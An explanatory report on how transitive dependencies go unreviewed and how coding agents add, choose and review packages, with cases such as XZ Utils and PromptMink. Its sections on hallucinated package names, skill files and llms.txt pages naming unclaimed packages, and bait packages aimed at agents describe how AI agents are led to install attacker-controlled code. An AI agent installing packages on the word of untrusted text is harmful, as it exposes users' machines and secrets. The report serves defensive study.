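# Reviewing transitive software dependencies with language model agents

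## What a dependency tree is and why most of it goes unread

Software developers rarely write a whole program themselves. For common jobs, such as reading a date or sending an email, they use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. Developers download packages from public services called registries, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and crates.io for Rust, whose packages are called crates. A package manager, a tool on the developer's machine, works out which packages a project needs and fetches them.

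A developer writing a tennis club's booking site in JavaScript might want two packages, a web framework and a mailer. These are the project's direct dependencies, and the developer lists them in the manifest, the file that names what a project needs directly. The framework needs a router, a template engine and a cookie parser. The router needs a URL parser, and the template engine needs an HTML escaper and a file watcher. The mailer needs a message encoder and the same HTML escaper, and the encoder needs a table of character sets. These eight additional packages are transitive dependencies, which a project uses only because another of its packages requires them. All ten packages together are the dependency tree.

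A manifest often gives a range of acceptable versions, so installing from the same manifest on different days can give different code. Many package managers therefore write a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the tree. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, note that developers can read this file to see what the package manager chose. In the tennis club's project, only the lockfile names the table of character sets.

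Installing the ten packages may run some of their code, because a package can include an install script, which runs automatically during installation. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Small World with High Risks*, a study of npm, that these scripts run with the user's own permissions. Once the site is live, JavaScript gives every package the full privileges of the application, so the package with the table of character sets could read the club's membership list and send it somewhere.

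### How large real trees are

The npm study covered 676,539 packages up to April 2018. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies per package rose from 1.3 to 2.8, while the number of transitive ones grew much faster, to about 80. Installing an average package also meant trusting 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Trust was also concentrated, with 391 maintainers each able to affect more than 10,000 packages.

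A newer count comes from Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, who resolved the trees of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. Arafat divides the number of transitive dependencies by the number of direct ones and calls the result amplification. For the booking site it is eight over two, or 4. The means for five of the ten ecosystems were:

| Ecosystem | Direct | Transitive | Amplification |
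|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.70 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.32 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.48 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 0.97 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.50 |

The last column averages each project's ratio, so a few extreme projects pull it up; one Maven project had a ratio of 198.5. The npm figure for direct dependencies is high partly because Arafat included packages that only a project's developers need. Fifty projects per ecosystem is also a small sample with a very wide spread.

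The number of transitive dependencies depends heavily on how they are counted. *PyPitfall* (2025) studied 378,573 Python packages and found an average of 129.6, compared with Arafat's 6.1. It counted a package each time it appeared in the tree, so the club's HTML escaper would count twice, and it covered far more of PyPI than the popular projects. The count without repeats is a better guide to how much there is to read.

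Most of these trees belong to packages, though, and finished products have bigger ones. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports a mean of 1,180 open source components per commercial application, up from 911 a year earlier. Black Duck sells software scanning, and its 947 codebases came from audits that companies had ordered, often before a merger, so they are not a random sample. But the audits include components that the academic counts miss. About 16% of the components turned up only through deeper analysis, because developers had copied them in by hand or included them without source code, and manifests don't list those.

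### Four checks that people call review

If the tennis club's developer claims to have reviewed the dependencies, that could mean four different things. The one that requires the least effort is a lookup, in which a tool such as npm audit compares the versions in a project with a database of published vulnerabilities, accidental flaws that an attacker could exploit. Such a tool can report only what somebody has already found and written up. It offers little protection against malicious packages, which contain code that the author or an intruder added to do harm. In one year, Black Duck added 8,899 advisories about malicious packages that CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, does not cover.

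The developer might instead have checked who published each package. That would catch a stranger imitating a well-known project, but not an attacker who has taken over the project itself. According to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, attackers deceived trusted maintainers of the npm packages debug and chalk in September 2025, and of axios in March 2026, and then published harmful updates. The attackers targeted these maintainers because of their good reputations.

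Popularity is the third check, and axios, with more than 100 million downloads a week, is a counterexample. People still rely on download counts. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The tool takes a list of assumptions a developer might make about a crate, each scored by how much the developer has to take on faith, and searches for the set with the lowest total from which "this crate is safe" follows logically. In the paper's worked example, assuming outright that the crate is safe scores 100. Arguing from its downloads scores 50, with 30 for the premise that it has many and 20 for the rule that a crate with many downloads is safe. Trusting its author and the author of the one crate it depends on scores 45, so the tool chooses that argument. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows what a developer who skips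 the code is assuming. An expert's audit can be added as another assumption, with a score that depends on how far the developer trusts the expert.

Reading the code is the only one of the four that can find harm nobody has reported yet, but it takes by far the most work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that checking one new release of each of the 400 most popular npm packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines.

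### How much of it anyone has read

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how much new code a second person had reviewed before release. They took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries (npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems) and up to ten recent updates of each package. Their tool traced changed lines to the commits, or recorded edits, that introduced them in the project's public repository, and looked for signs on GitHub that someone other than the author had reviewed those commits. Code review coverage is the share of traceable changed lines whose commits showed such signs.

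Across 24,610 updates, the median review coverage was 27.2%. Coverage was complete for 11.0% of updates and zero for 36.5%. For 9.0% of packages, every update in the sample was fully reviewed. PyPI had the highest median, at 52.7%, and npm the lowest, at 5.9%. The npm figure is probably too low because many npm packages contain machine-translated code that the tool could not trace, although the median was only slightly higher (6.1%) among updates whose files could all be traced. However, the method was lenient in counting a change as reviewed whenever one account proposed it and a different account merged it, however briefly the second person had looked.

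These were also the most downloaded packages, in data from 2021, and the reviewers were colleagues within each project. For *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) asked 285 Rust developers whether they review the packages they install. Only 24% said that they often or always review the incoming changes before adding or updating a package. About half (51%) said that the contributors' reputation often or always affects how carefully they look. When asked what else mattered, respondents most often named popularity.

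Respondents gave mostly practical reasons for not reading dependency code. Projects have too many dependencies, especially transitive ones, and reading them takes time that employers do not pay for. Some thought malicious code too rare to justify the effort. Others trusted the community and its tools to catch problems, though a few suspected that this trust was misplaced. There is little reason to assume that somebody has checked a change if only a quarter of developers regularly read the changes and far fewer than half of the changes get a second look before release. Reputation also looks unreliable, because in 87 of 736 pairings where the records showed that one person had reviewed the other's code, the respondent had never heard of the other person.

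### Attempts to share the reading

Many projects depend on the same packages, so one careful review of a package could serve them all. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that vetting the 1,500 npm packages that most others depend on would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average install to a tenth. The Rust community has gone furthest in trying something like this by hand, using two tools.

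The first is Mozilla's cargo-vet. The tool's manual, *Cargo Vet*, says that people do not ordinarily audit open source packages mainly because it is too much work, so the tool lets organisations use one another's audits. According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, when a developer proposes a change that brings in new third-party code, the tool checks whether an organisation the project trusts has audited that exact version. If none has, the tool refuses the change and searches a list of well-known organisations for an audit the project could import. If it finds none, the developer has to review the code, but often only the differences from a version that somebody has already audited.

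Several large users contribute, including Google, which publishes audits of the crates in its open source projects. ChromeOS aims to have all its third-party Rust code audited, according to the notes in its *cargo-vet* directory. Aranya, a smaller project, requires a person to inspect the code rather than relying on automated checks alone. *cargo-vet* remains a niche tool, with about 13,900 downloads a month in January 2026, according to its Lib.rs page.

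Mozilla's auditing tool has a deliberate gap. Setup takes about five minutes because the tool exempts every package the project already uses, so nobody has to read them. Later audits may cover only what has changed since an exempt version. Mozilla argues that this still protects against future attacks, which seems right, but a project can pass every check while most of its tree remains unread.

The second tool, cargo-crev, relies on individuals instead of organisations. Reviewers publish cryptographically signed reviews, and each user chooses which reviewers to trust and, through them, which others to trust. Crev, the wider system behind the tool, calls for reviews of a package's whole code, not only its latest changes. This closes the gap that exemptions leave in cargo-vet, but it makes each review more work, and volunteers reviewed few crates. An undated forum announcement, *"Rust code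 reviews" web site for cargo-crev*, reported a little over 900 reviews of about 500 crates. Crates.io had 92,231 crates when Hamer and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and 2023.

### XZ Utils

In March 2024 a backdoor was found in XZ Utils, a widely used data compression library that hardly anyone had examined. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as an unpaid hobby. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that someone using the name Jia Tan began submitting improvements in 2021, and that when another account pressured Collin, he replied that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future.

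Jia Tan's activity lasted from October 2021 to March 2024. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed it from the project's commits, GitHub records and mailing lists. Much of it looked like ordinary, helpful work. Jia Tan contributed code in 2022 and did most of the routine maintenance in 2023. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained the backdoor. On an affected machine, it let anyone with a particular secret key bypass the login check of OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

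OpenSSH itself does not use XZ Utils. Several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd depends on the XZ Utils compression library. An administrator could have read every line of the original OpenSSH code without seeing either dependency.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor through slow logins while investigating odd behaviour on his test systems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. On the day of Freund's report, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), advising users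 to go back to an earlier version. The damage was limited because the distributions that had adopted the two affected versions had mostly done so in pre-releases.

The checks that take less effort than reading the code would all have passed XZ Utils. No database listed a vulnerability, the release came from a recognised maintainer, and the library was widely used. Reading the code might have caught the backdoor, but only if the reader had opened the right files. Part of the backdoor was in the release archives but missing from the public repository, where a reviewer would usually look. Such a mismatch is not suspicious in itself. Imtiaz and Williams found at least one file that was missing from the repository in 20.1% of the updates they studied, usually for innocent reasons such as automatic generation, and they had to leave those files out of their coverage figures.

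### Two claims about agents

Language models can act as coding agents or reviewer agents. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to write code, edit files (including manifests) and run commands. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that coding agents regularly add, remove and update packages in real projects. A reviewer agent is a language model system asked to judge whether third-party code is safe to use. Its verdict is its decision on a package version, such as benign or malicious. The same model can choose a package and then review it.

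One claim about these systems is that they make it practical to read dependencies. Lack of time is the main obstacle in both Mozilla's account and the Rust survey, and a model can go through a package without taking up a volunteer's evening. But the claim holds only if the reviews are also accurate, which two rates measure. The detection rate is the share of malicious packages that a reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless packages that it flags. If the detection rate is low, attacks get through, and a high false alarm rate means that people who already lacked time have to check the flagged packages themselves.

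The other claim is that agents lead people to trust more code that nobody has read. Agents could add packages faster than anyone checks them, and AWS already describes organisations moving towards agents that install dependencies with limited human review. Agents' verdicts could also have this effect, if a developer who used to skim the changes now only glances at the word "benign". AWS expects attackers to write packages with AI reviewers in mind, which would make that verdict least reliable for malicious packages.

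The two claims are compatible, because agents might read far more of the tree than people ever did while the tree grows even faster. Much depends on whether an agent's verdict deserves to count as a reading. If reviewer agents reliably find harm that nobody has reported, it does, and the tennis club's developer can consider the table of character sets read. Otherwise, the developer has to take the verdict on faith, as with a download count.

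## Choosing packages: what coding agents add and install

Suppose the tennis club's developer asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets members copy their bookings into a calendar. The agent could write the code itself, use a package that the project already has, or add a new one. To add one, it edits the manifest or runs a package manager command. The new package's own dependencies come with it, and nobody at the club has to look at any of this code first.

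The more often agents choose a new package, the faster the unread part of the dependency tree grows. How much this growth matters depends on which packages and versions they pick.

### How often agents add packages

Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Two research teams studied the same subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 popular repositories and formed opposite impressions.

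Twist and Zhang (2026) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that agents rarely add packages. They examined 26,760 pull requests in the dataset's four most common languages, counting TypeScript and JavaScript as one. In 21.8% of them, the agent wrote code that imports an external package, but only 345 pull requests (1.3%) added a new package to a manifest. Agents were apparently using packages that the project already had. The share of pull requests that added a package was highest for C#, at 6.1%, followed by Python, at 2.8%. The 345 pull requests added 2,128 packages, an average of about six each, partly because a few of them set up new projects. Many of the new packages were for testing and development, not for the finished program.

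Singla and colleagues counted changes to manifests instead of pull requests, and classed each change as an addition, a removal or a version update. They found 117,062 changes across pull requests by agents and by people. Agents made 53,277 of these, and 45% of the agents' changes were additions. Singla and colleagues concluded that agents frequently introduce new dependencies.

The 1.3% and the 45% measure different things. If an agent opens 100 pull requests and only one changes the manifest, by adding 20 packages, then 1% of its pull requests add a dependency, but 100% of its dependency changes are additions.

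That does not explain the whole disagreement, though. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents, more than ten times the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang found in four-fifths of the same pull requests. Singla and colleagues included more ecosystems (seven), but neither paper explains so large a gap. Twist and Zhang's count for TypeScript and JavaScript looks too low. They found new packages in only 9 of 7,480 pull requests, although 2,847 of these imported external packages and JavaScript projects tend to have many direct dependencies. Both teams used pattern matching to find package names in the changed lines. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that this can miss cases, and it could also count too many. The true share of agents' pull requests that add a package is probably above 1.3%, though most may still add none.

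Agents made fewer dependency changes per pull request than people did. The 6,618 pull requests by people contained 63,785 changes, or 9.6 per pull request, compared with 1.6 for agents. A gap that wide suggests that the two groups were doing different kinds of work, so it does not show that agents make fewer changes when doing the same work.

Both studies also describe agents from mid-2025 or earlier. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the data collection ended on 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the pull requests and Anthropic's Claude Code opened only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Twist and Zhang suspect that agents added few packages partly because they had trouble installing them. If so, the share may have risen as agents improved.

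Pull requests also leave out two things that matter for security. The first is any package the agent installed and then removed before opening the pull request. Its install scripts, if it had any, would already have run on the developer's machine. The second is transitive dependencies, which a manifest doesn't list. Going by Arafat's figures for npm, an addition can bring in several times as many packages as the agent listed.

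In a more recent experiment, from late 2026, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 short programming tasks to two agents, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They built each task around one very popular package without mentioning it. For example, one task asked for a new Python project for heavy numerical computation, for which a programmer would normally use NumPy. Each agent tried each task three times.

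Opus 5.5 declared the intended package in 146 of its 180 runs and finished the other 34 without declaring any dependency. Since every task invited the use of a package, the overall share is weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday work. In the npm tasks, however, Opus 5.5 used the package in only 9 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 8, so these agents do not install a package every time a popular one fits.

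### Versions with known vulnerabilities

Singla and colleagues checked whether a public database already listed a vulnerability in each package version that a pull request added or switched to when the author opened the pull request. They also counted the changes that got rid of a vulnerable version, and subtracted the number that introduced one to get a net effect.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
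| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices of a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those choices for which a patched version existed | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of those choices that only a new major version would fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions one and a half times as often as people did, although both did so rarely. The two groups' net effects differ much more, but about four-fifths of that difference comes from the larger number of fixes that people made. People may have opened many of their pull requests to fix vulnerabilities, while agents were building features. Singla and colleagues do not know whether the two groups had similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context. The vulnerabilities that agents introduced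 were less often critical than those that people introduced (12.0% compared with 23.3%).

The share of vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed is more informative, because it does not depend on the comparison with people. In about seven out of eight cases, an agent could have found a safer version by checking a vulnerability database, without reading any code. If the tennis club's developer runs npm audit after each change the agent makes, it should catch most of these mistakes. Fixing them can take more work, because more than a third of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a new major version, which may break code written for the old one.

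### Outdated versions

An agent that recalls a version number from its training data will often choose an old one, because the data end before anyone uses the model. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happens. They called a declaration stale if it would not fetch the package's latest stable release as of 2 October 2026. A range with no upper limit, such as "version 2 or later", was not stale, because it allows the latest release. They included only valid runs, in which the agent declared the intended package.

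Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both figures depend heavily on a single ecosystem:

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
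| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All six | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |

GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs, such as tests, when a project changes. Developers build these jobs from reusable steps published by others, and they type the version of each step into a file. No package manager command fills in the version, so both agents relied on memory. For example, they specified version 4 of a common step when the latest release was 7.0.1.

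For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly ran a package manager command, which looks up the latest release automatically. They had no stale runs there, though the npm result rests on very few runs. The large difference between the agents in Maven also came from how often they looked up versions. Opus 5.5 consulted the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. Lookups did not always help, as DeepSeek twice used a search service with an out-of-date index and once saw the latest release but chose an older one "for predictability".

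A stale version is not necessarily a mistake. In one task, the project used a very old version of Java, and both agents usually chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin because newer ones would not have worked with it. Stale versions are not necessarily vulnerable either, and Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the ones in their experiment were. They cite a finding by Cox and colleagues that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues.

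The latest release is not always the safe choice either. Sharma and colleagues built a tool that makes agents choose it, but the harmful updates to debug, chalk and axios were new releases. An agent that always fetches the newest version will install a harmful update if it runs before somebody notices the attack and the registry removes that version. Old versions, however, are more likely to contain flaws that somebody has already reported.

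### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. A hallucinated name does little harm while it is unregistered, because there is nothing to install. But anyone can register the name and publish malicious code under it, and the next developer or agent to follow the same recommendation would install that code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, measured how often 16 models that were among the best at writing code in early 2024 named packages that did not exist. They gave each model about 19,000 Python and JavaScript problems. They collected package names from the install commands in the answers and by asking the model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as hallucinated if the registry did not list it. On average, 19.6% of the packages were hallucinated. The rate was about 5% for commercial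 models and about 21% for open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

When Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same question, about 45% of the invented package names came back every time, so an attacker could learn which names to register by asking the model. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and DeepSeek models the packages each had recommended, the models identified the nonexistent ones with about 80% accuracy.

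Some early estimates of how often models hallucinate packages were too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that a language's built-in modules do not appear in any registry, so a simple registry check counts them as hallucinated. In tests of small open models, this error raised the measured rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

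Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put Spracklen and colleagues' questions to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov excluded built-in modules and checked the remaining names against the live registries in two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented names, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one. This is about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The biggest change is that DeepSeek's model, the only one with openly available weights, did no worse than the others.

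Even these rates may not apply to the newest coding agents. All five models in Churilov's test are older than Opus 5.5, and they answered from memory, without tools. An agent can check that a package exists before using it, as TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes Claude Code doing with a web search. An agent will also get an error message if it tries to install a package under an unregistered name. Agents therefore probably leave fewer invented names in finished code than the models Churilov tested.

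Lookups have limits, however. Djire and colleagues found that giving small models registry information lowered the rate in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. An agent may also skip the check if told to. When Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking for it in the registry, it tried to write the name into the manifest, and their tool, which also rejects nonexistent packages, blocked the edit. Spracklen and colleagues note that a lookup also fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists.

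The danger therefore depends on how many invented names people register. Of the 2,282 that Churilov collected, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. One had contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty package, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some of the owners may have been researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

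All five models invented the same 104 names, which makes these the most attractive to an attacker. An earlier version of Churilov's list of them was public by mistake for those six months, which provides some evidence on whether attackers watch for such names. Only one of the 104 gained an owner, compared with 24 of the other 2,178. Publishing the list evidently did not cause a rush to register them, although the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

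As a very rough estimate from these figures, about one package mention in 2,000 would point to an invented name that somebody has since registered, assuming the registered names come up as often as the other invented ones. Most of those would not lead to any known malware. But Churilov found at least 23 other names suggested by the models whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it. Attackers may have chosen some of these names simply to catch typing errors. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 differ by one character from a real package.

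### Instructions that name unclaimed packages

An agent may also take an invented package name from something it reads, however rarely its own model invents names. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes one such name, react-codeshift. A language model made it up, and people then copied it between skill files, which teach agents how to do particular tasks. No package of that name existed until Eriksen registered it on npm in January 2026, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it. Eriksen's package was empty, yet it was soon getting downloads, some of them from agents.

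Large companies make similar mistakes in their own documentation. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a plain-text guide to the site for AI systems. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup examined these files on 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. They found 8,265 files, counting a longer variant that many sites also publish. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered.

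TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists the causes as human error, packages that had since been renamed or abandoned, and documentation that a language model had made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

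The test shows that coding agents inside large companies will install a package because a vendor's documentation names it, even if a stranger registered the name that same day. The vendor had written the instruction in good faith, and the stranger only had to claim the name. Checking that the package existed would not have helped, because the stranger had already registered it.

A few dozen installations from a handful of names don't show how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. Neither account separates installations by agents acting alone from those a person approved. Some of the machines may also have been isolated test environments with nothing worth stealing. The 120 sites are just under 2% of the domains in the scan. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, told an interviewer that agents treat vendors' documentation as fact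 and that the people supervising them do not question it either. The test shows that some agents treat documentation this way, but it did not measure how common that is.

### A harmless package with a malicious dependency

In the campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, the harm came from a transitive dependency. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The attackers published packages that offered useful functions to cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code. Most of their dependencies were popular, genuine packages such as axios, but a few were the attackers' own and stole data.

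One victim was openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. On 28 February 2026, a commit that lists Claude Opus as a co-author added a bait package called @solana-launchpad/sdk as a dependency. The bait package required @validate-sdk/v2, which posed as a data validation tool but searched the machine for passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. This gave the attackers access to users' cryptocurrency wallets. Later versions could also copy whole projects and let the attackers log in to the machine remotely.

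Anyone who checked only the new line in openpaw-graveyard's manifest would have seen only the bait package's name. Reading the bait package's code would not have revealed the theft either, because the code that carried it out was in the bait package's dependency. Because openpaw-graveyard was itself published on npm, the malicious package was one level deeper for that program's users.

The arrangement also made the attackers hard to remove from npm. When npm removed an earlier malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day, then released a version of the bait package that required the replacement. The bait package stayed on npm and kept whatever reputation it had built. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages in the campaign.

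The agent's role in this is less clear. The title of Pezo's article blames Claude, but the record shows only that Claude helped write the change. The developer may have asked for that package by name, or the model may have found and recommended it.

Pezo also argues that the attackers mainly targeted coding agents, citing the elaborate descriptions they wrote praising the packages, and that the packages were better at fooling agents than people. The evidence is thin. Besides openpaw-graveyard, Pezo cites only a bot that wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had used the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency. Pezo gives no count of the people who installed the same packages to compare with these two cases. ReversingLabs also sells tools for scanning dependencies, including ones for coding agents, so it benefits if the threat looks large.

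Even so, the case shows that a change written with an agent's help can bring in a malicious package that isn't listed in the manifest. Estimating how often that happens would require a log of every package agents download, including transitive dependencies and packages they later remove. Someone would then have to work out which packages were malicious, which means reading the code of any that nobody has reported yet.

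## Reading a package for malicious code

The simplest method is to give a language model a package's code and ask whether the code is malicious. This works well enough for short packages, but many are too long for a model to read at once, and a few harmful lines are easy to overlook among thousands of harmless ones. Some researchers therefore cut the code down to the parts that could do harm before the model reads it. Others have a cheap model screen every package, so that a more capable agent investigates only the suspicious ones.

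Each of these designs has caught more than 90% of the malicious packages in at least one published test. But nearly all of those packages came from collections of known malware, and results usually get worse when the attacks are newer than the model.

### Giving the model whole files

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models one file from each of 103 Python packages, 10 of them malicious and 93 harmless. They asked for a verdict on each file, using five styles of prompt and up to three temperatures (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary).

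They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two figures. Recall is the same as the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that flags all 10 malicious files and 10 harmless ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. Flagging all 103 files would give an F1 just under 0.2.

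Averaged over all prompts and temperatures, the models' scores ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models rarely missed malicious files and more often erred by flagging harmless ones. In 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, most of the flagged files were harmless (precision below 0.5). In only 1.6% did the model miss more than half of the malicious files (recall below 0.5).

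The choice of prompt had a large effect on detection. A plain request for a verdict gave an average F1 of 0.74, while a prompt that included worked examples gave 0.23, hardly better than flagging everything. Gemma 4 31B scored a perfect 1.0 with the plain request and 0.15 with a prompt that told it to explore several lines of reasoning. A developer who changes the prompt could therefore make a good reviewer useless without noticing.

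These scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on ordinary packages. Ryan and colleagues chose the shortest harmless packages with at least 20 lines of code, so the longest had 260 lines. With only 10 malicious files, a single miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. The low scores may also be out of date, because most of the models were small open ones and none was a current frontier model.

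Ryan and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the malicious behaviours in a package. They took 370 malicious packages in which people had labelled the harmful lines, and asked each model which of 47 specific behaviours were present, such as running system commands or sending data to an unknown party. The average F1, weighted towards common behaviours, was 0.48. It rose to 0.69 when a model only had to identify the right one of seven broad categories.

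The models missed 59% of the labelled behaviours and reported others that were not there. Ryan and colleagues attribute many of these errors to keywords. For example, a script that downloads a safe program often led a model to report that the package was fetching malware. Some of the omissions are more excusable, because a model cannot tell from the code alone that a package's name imitates a popular one or that its author has published malware before.

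The verdict on whether a package is malicious is therefore more reliable than the explanation of what it does. About 92% of the answers named at least one behaviour correctly, which may be enough to justify flagging the package, but only 0.3% listed exactly the right behaviours. Anyone who wants to know what a malicious package did to their computer still has to read the code.

The other weakness of this design is its handling of long files. Every model has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens each, 166 of them malicious. The files came from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. The researchers work at Socket, which sells package scanning.

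The scanners used three newer models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and two methods. In one method, the model gave its verdict in a single answer, and in the other, it criticised and revised its first report. Depending on the model and method, the scanners could process between 69% and 86% of the files. They missed between 28% and 40% of the malicious files, counting any they could not process as missed.

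False alarms were much rarer than in the test by Ryan and colleagues. Even after changes that let them process nearly every file, the scanners flagged at most 2.9% of the harmless ones. False alarms may therefore be mainly a problem with older and smaller models.

### Cutting the code down to what could do harm

Before building a tool to shorten the code, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, checked whether shortening would help. They took 250 malicious projects, 50 in each of five programming languages, and showed each one to the model DeepSeek-V3 in three forms:

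| What the model read | Too long to process | Missed, of those processed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| All files containing sensitive operations | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| A short extract, or slice, that people cut out by hand | 0% | 0.5% |

The miss rates leave out the projects that were too long. If those count as misses, the rate rises to nearly 30% for whole repositories and about 13% for files, so short slices help more than the last column suggests. But the people who cut the slices already knew which code was malicious. All 250 projects were also malicious, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

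The researchers' tool, MalTotal, makes the slices automatically:

1. It searches the project for sensitive operations. It has a list of 2,147 built-in functions that run commands, use the network, handle files, read private data or encrypt and encode data. When the project uses a function from another package, a language model reads that function and decides whether it is sensitive too.
2. If the project has no sensitive operations, the tool stops. Otherwise it builds a graph of the program, which records which functions call which others, where each value comes from and which conditions decide whether a line runs.
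3. From each sensitive operation, it works backwards through the graph and collects the code that could affect that operation, following up to three levels of function calls. It merges slices that overlap heavily.
4. DeepSeek-V3 reads each slice and decides whether it is malicious.

If the package with the table of character sets also contained code that sent the tennis club's membership list to a stranger, MalTotal would start at the line that sends the data and trace the data back to the line that opens the membership file. The model would then receive those two lines close together, without the long table between them.

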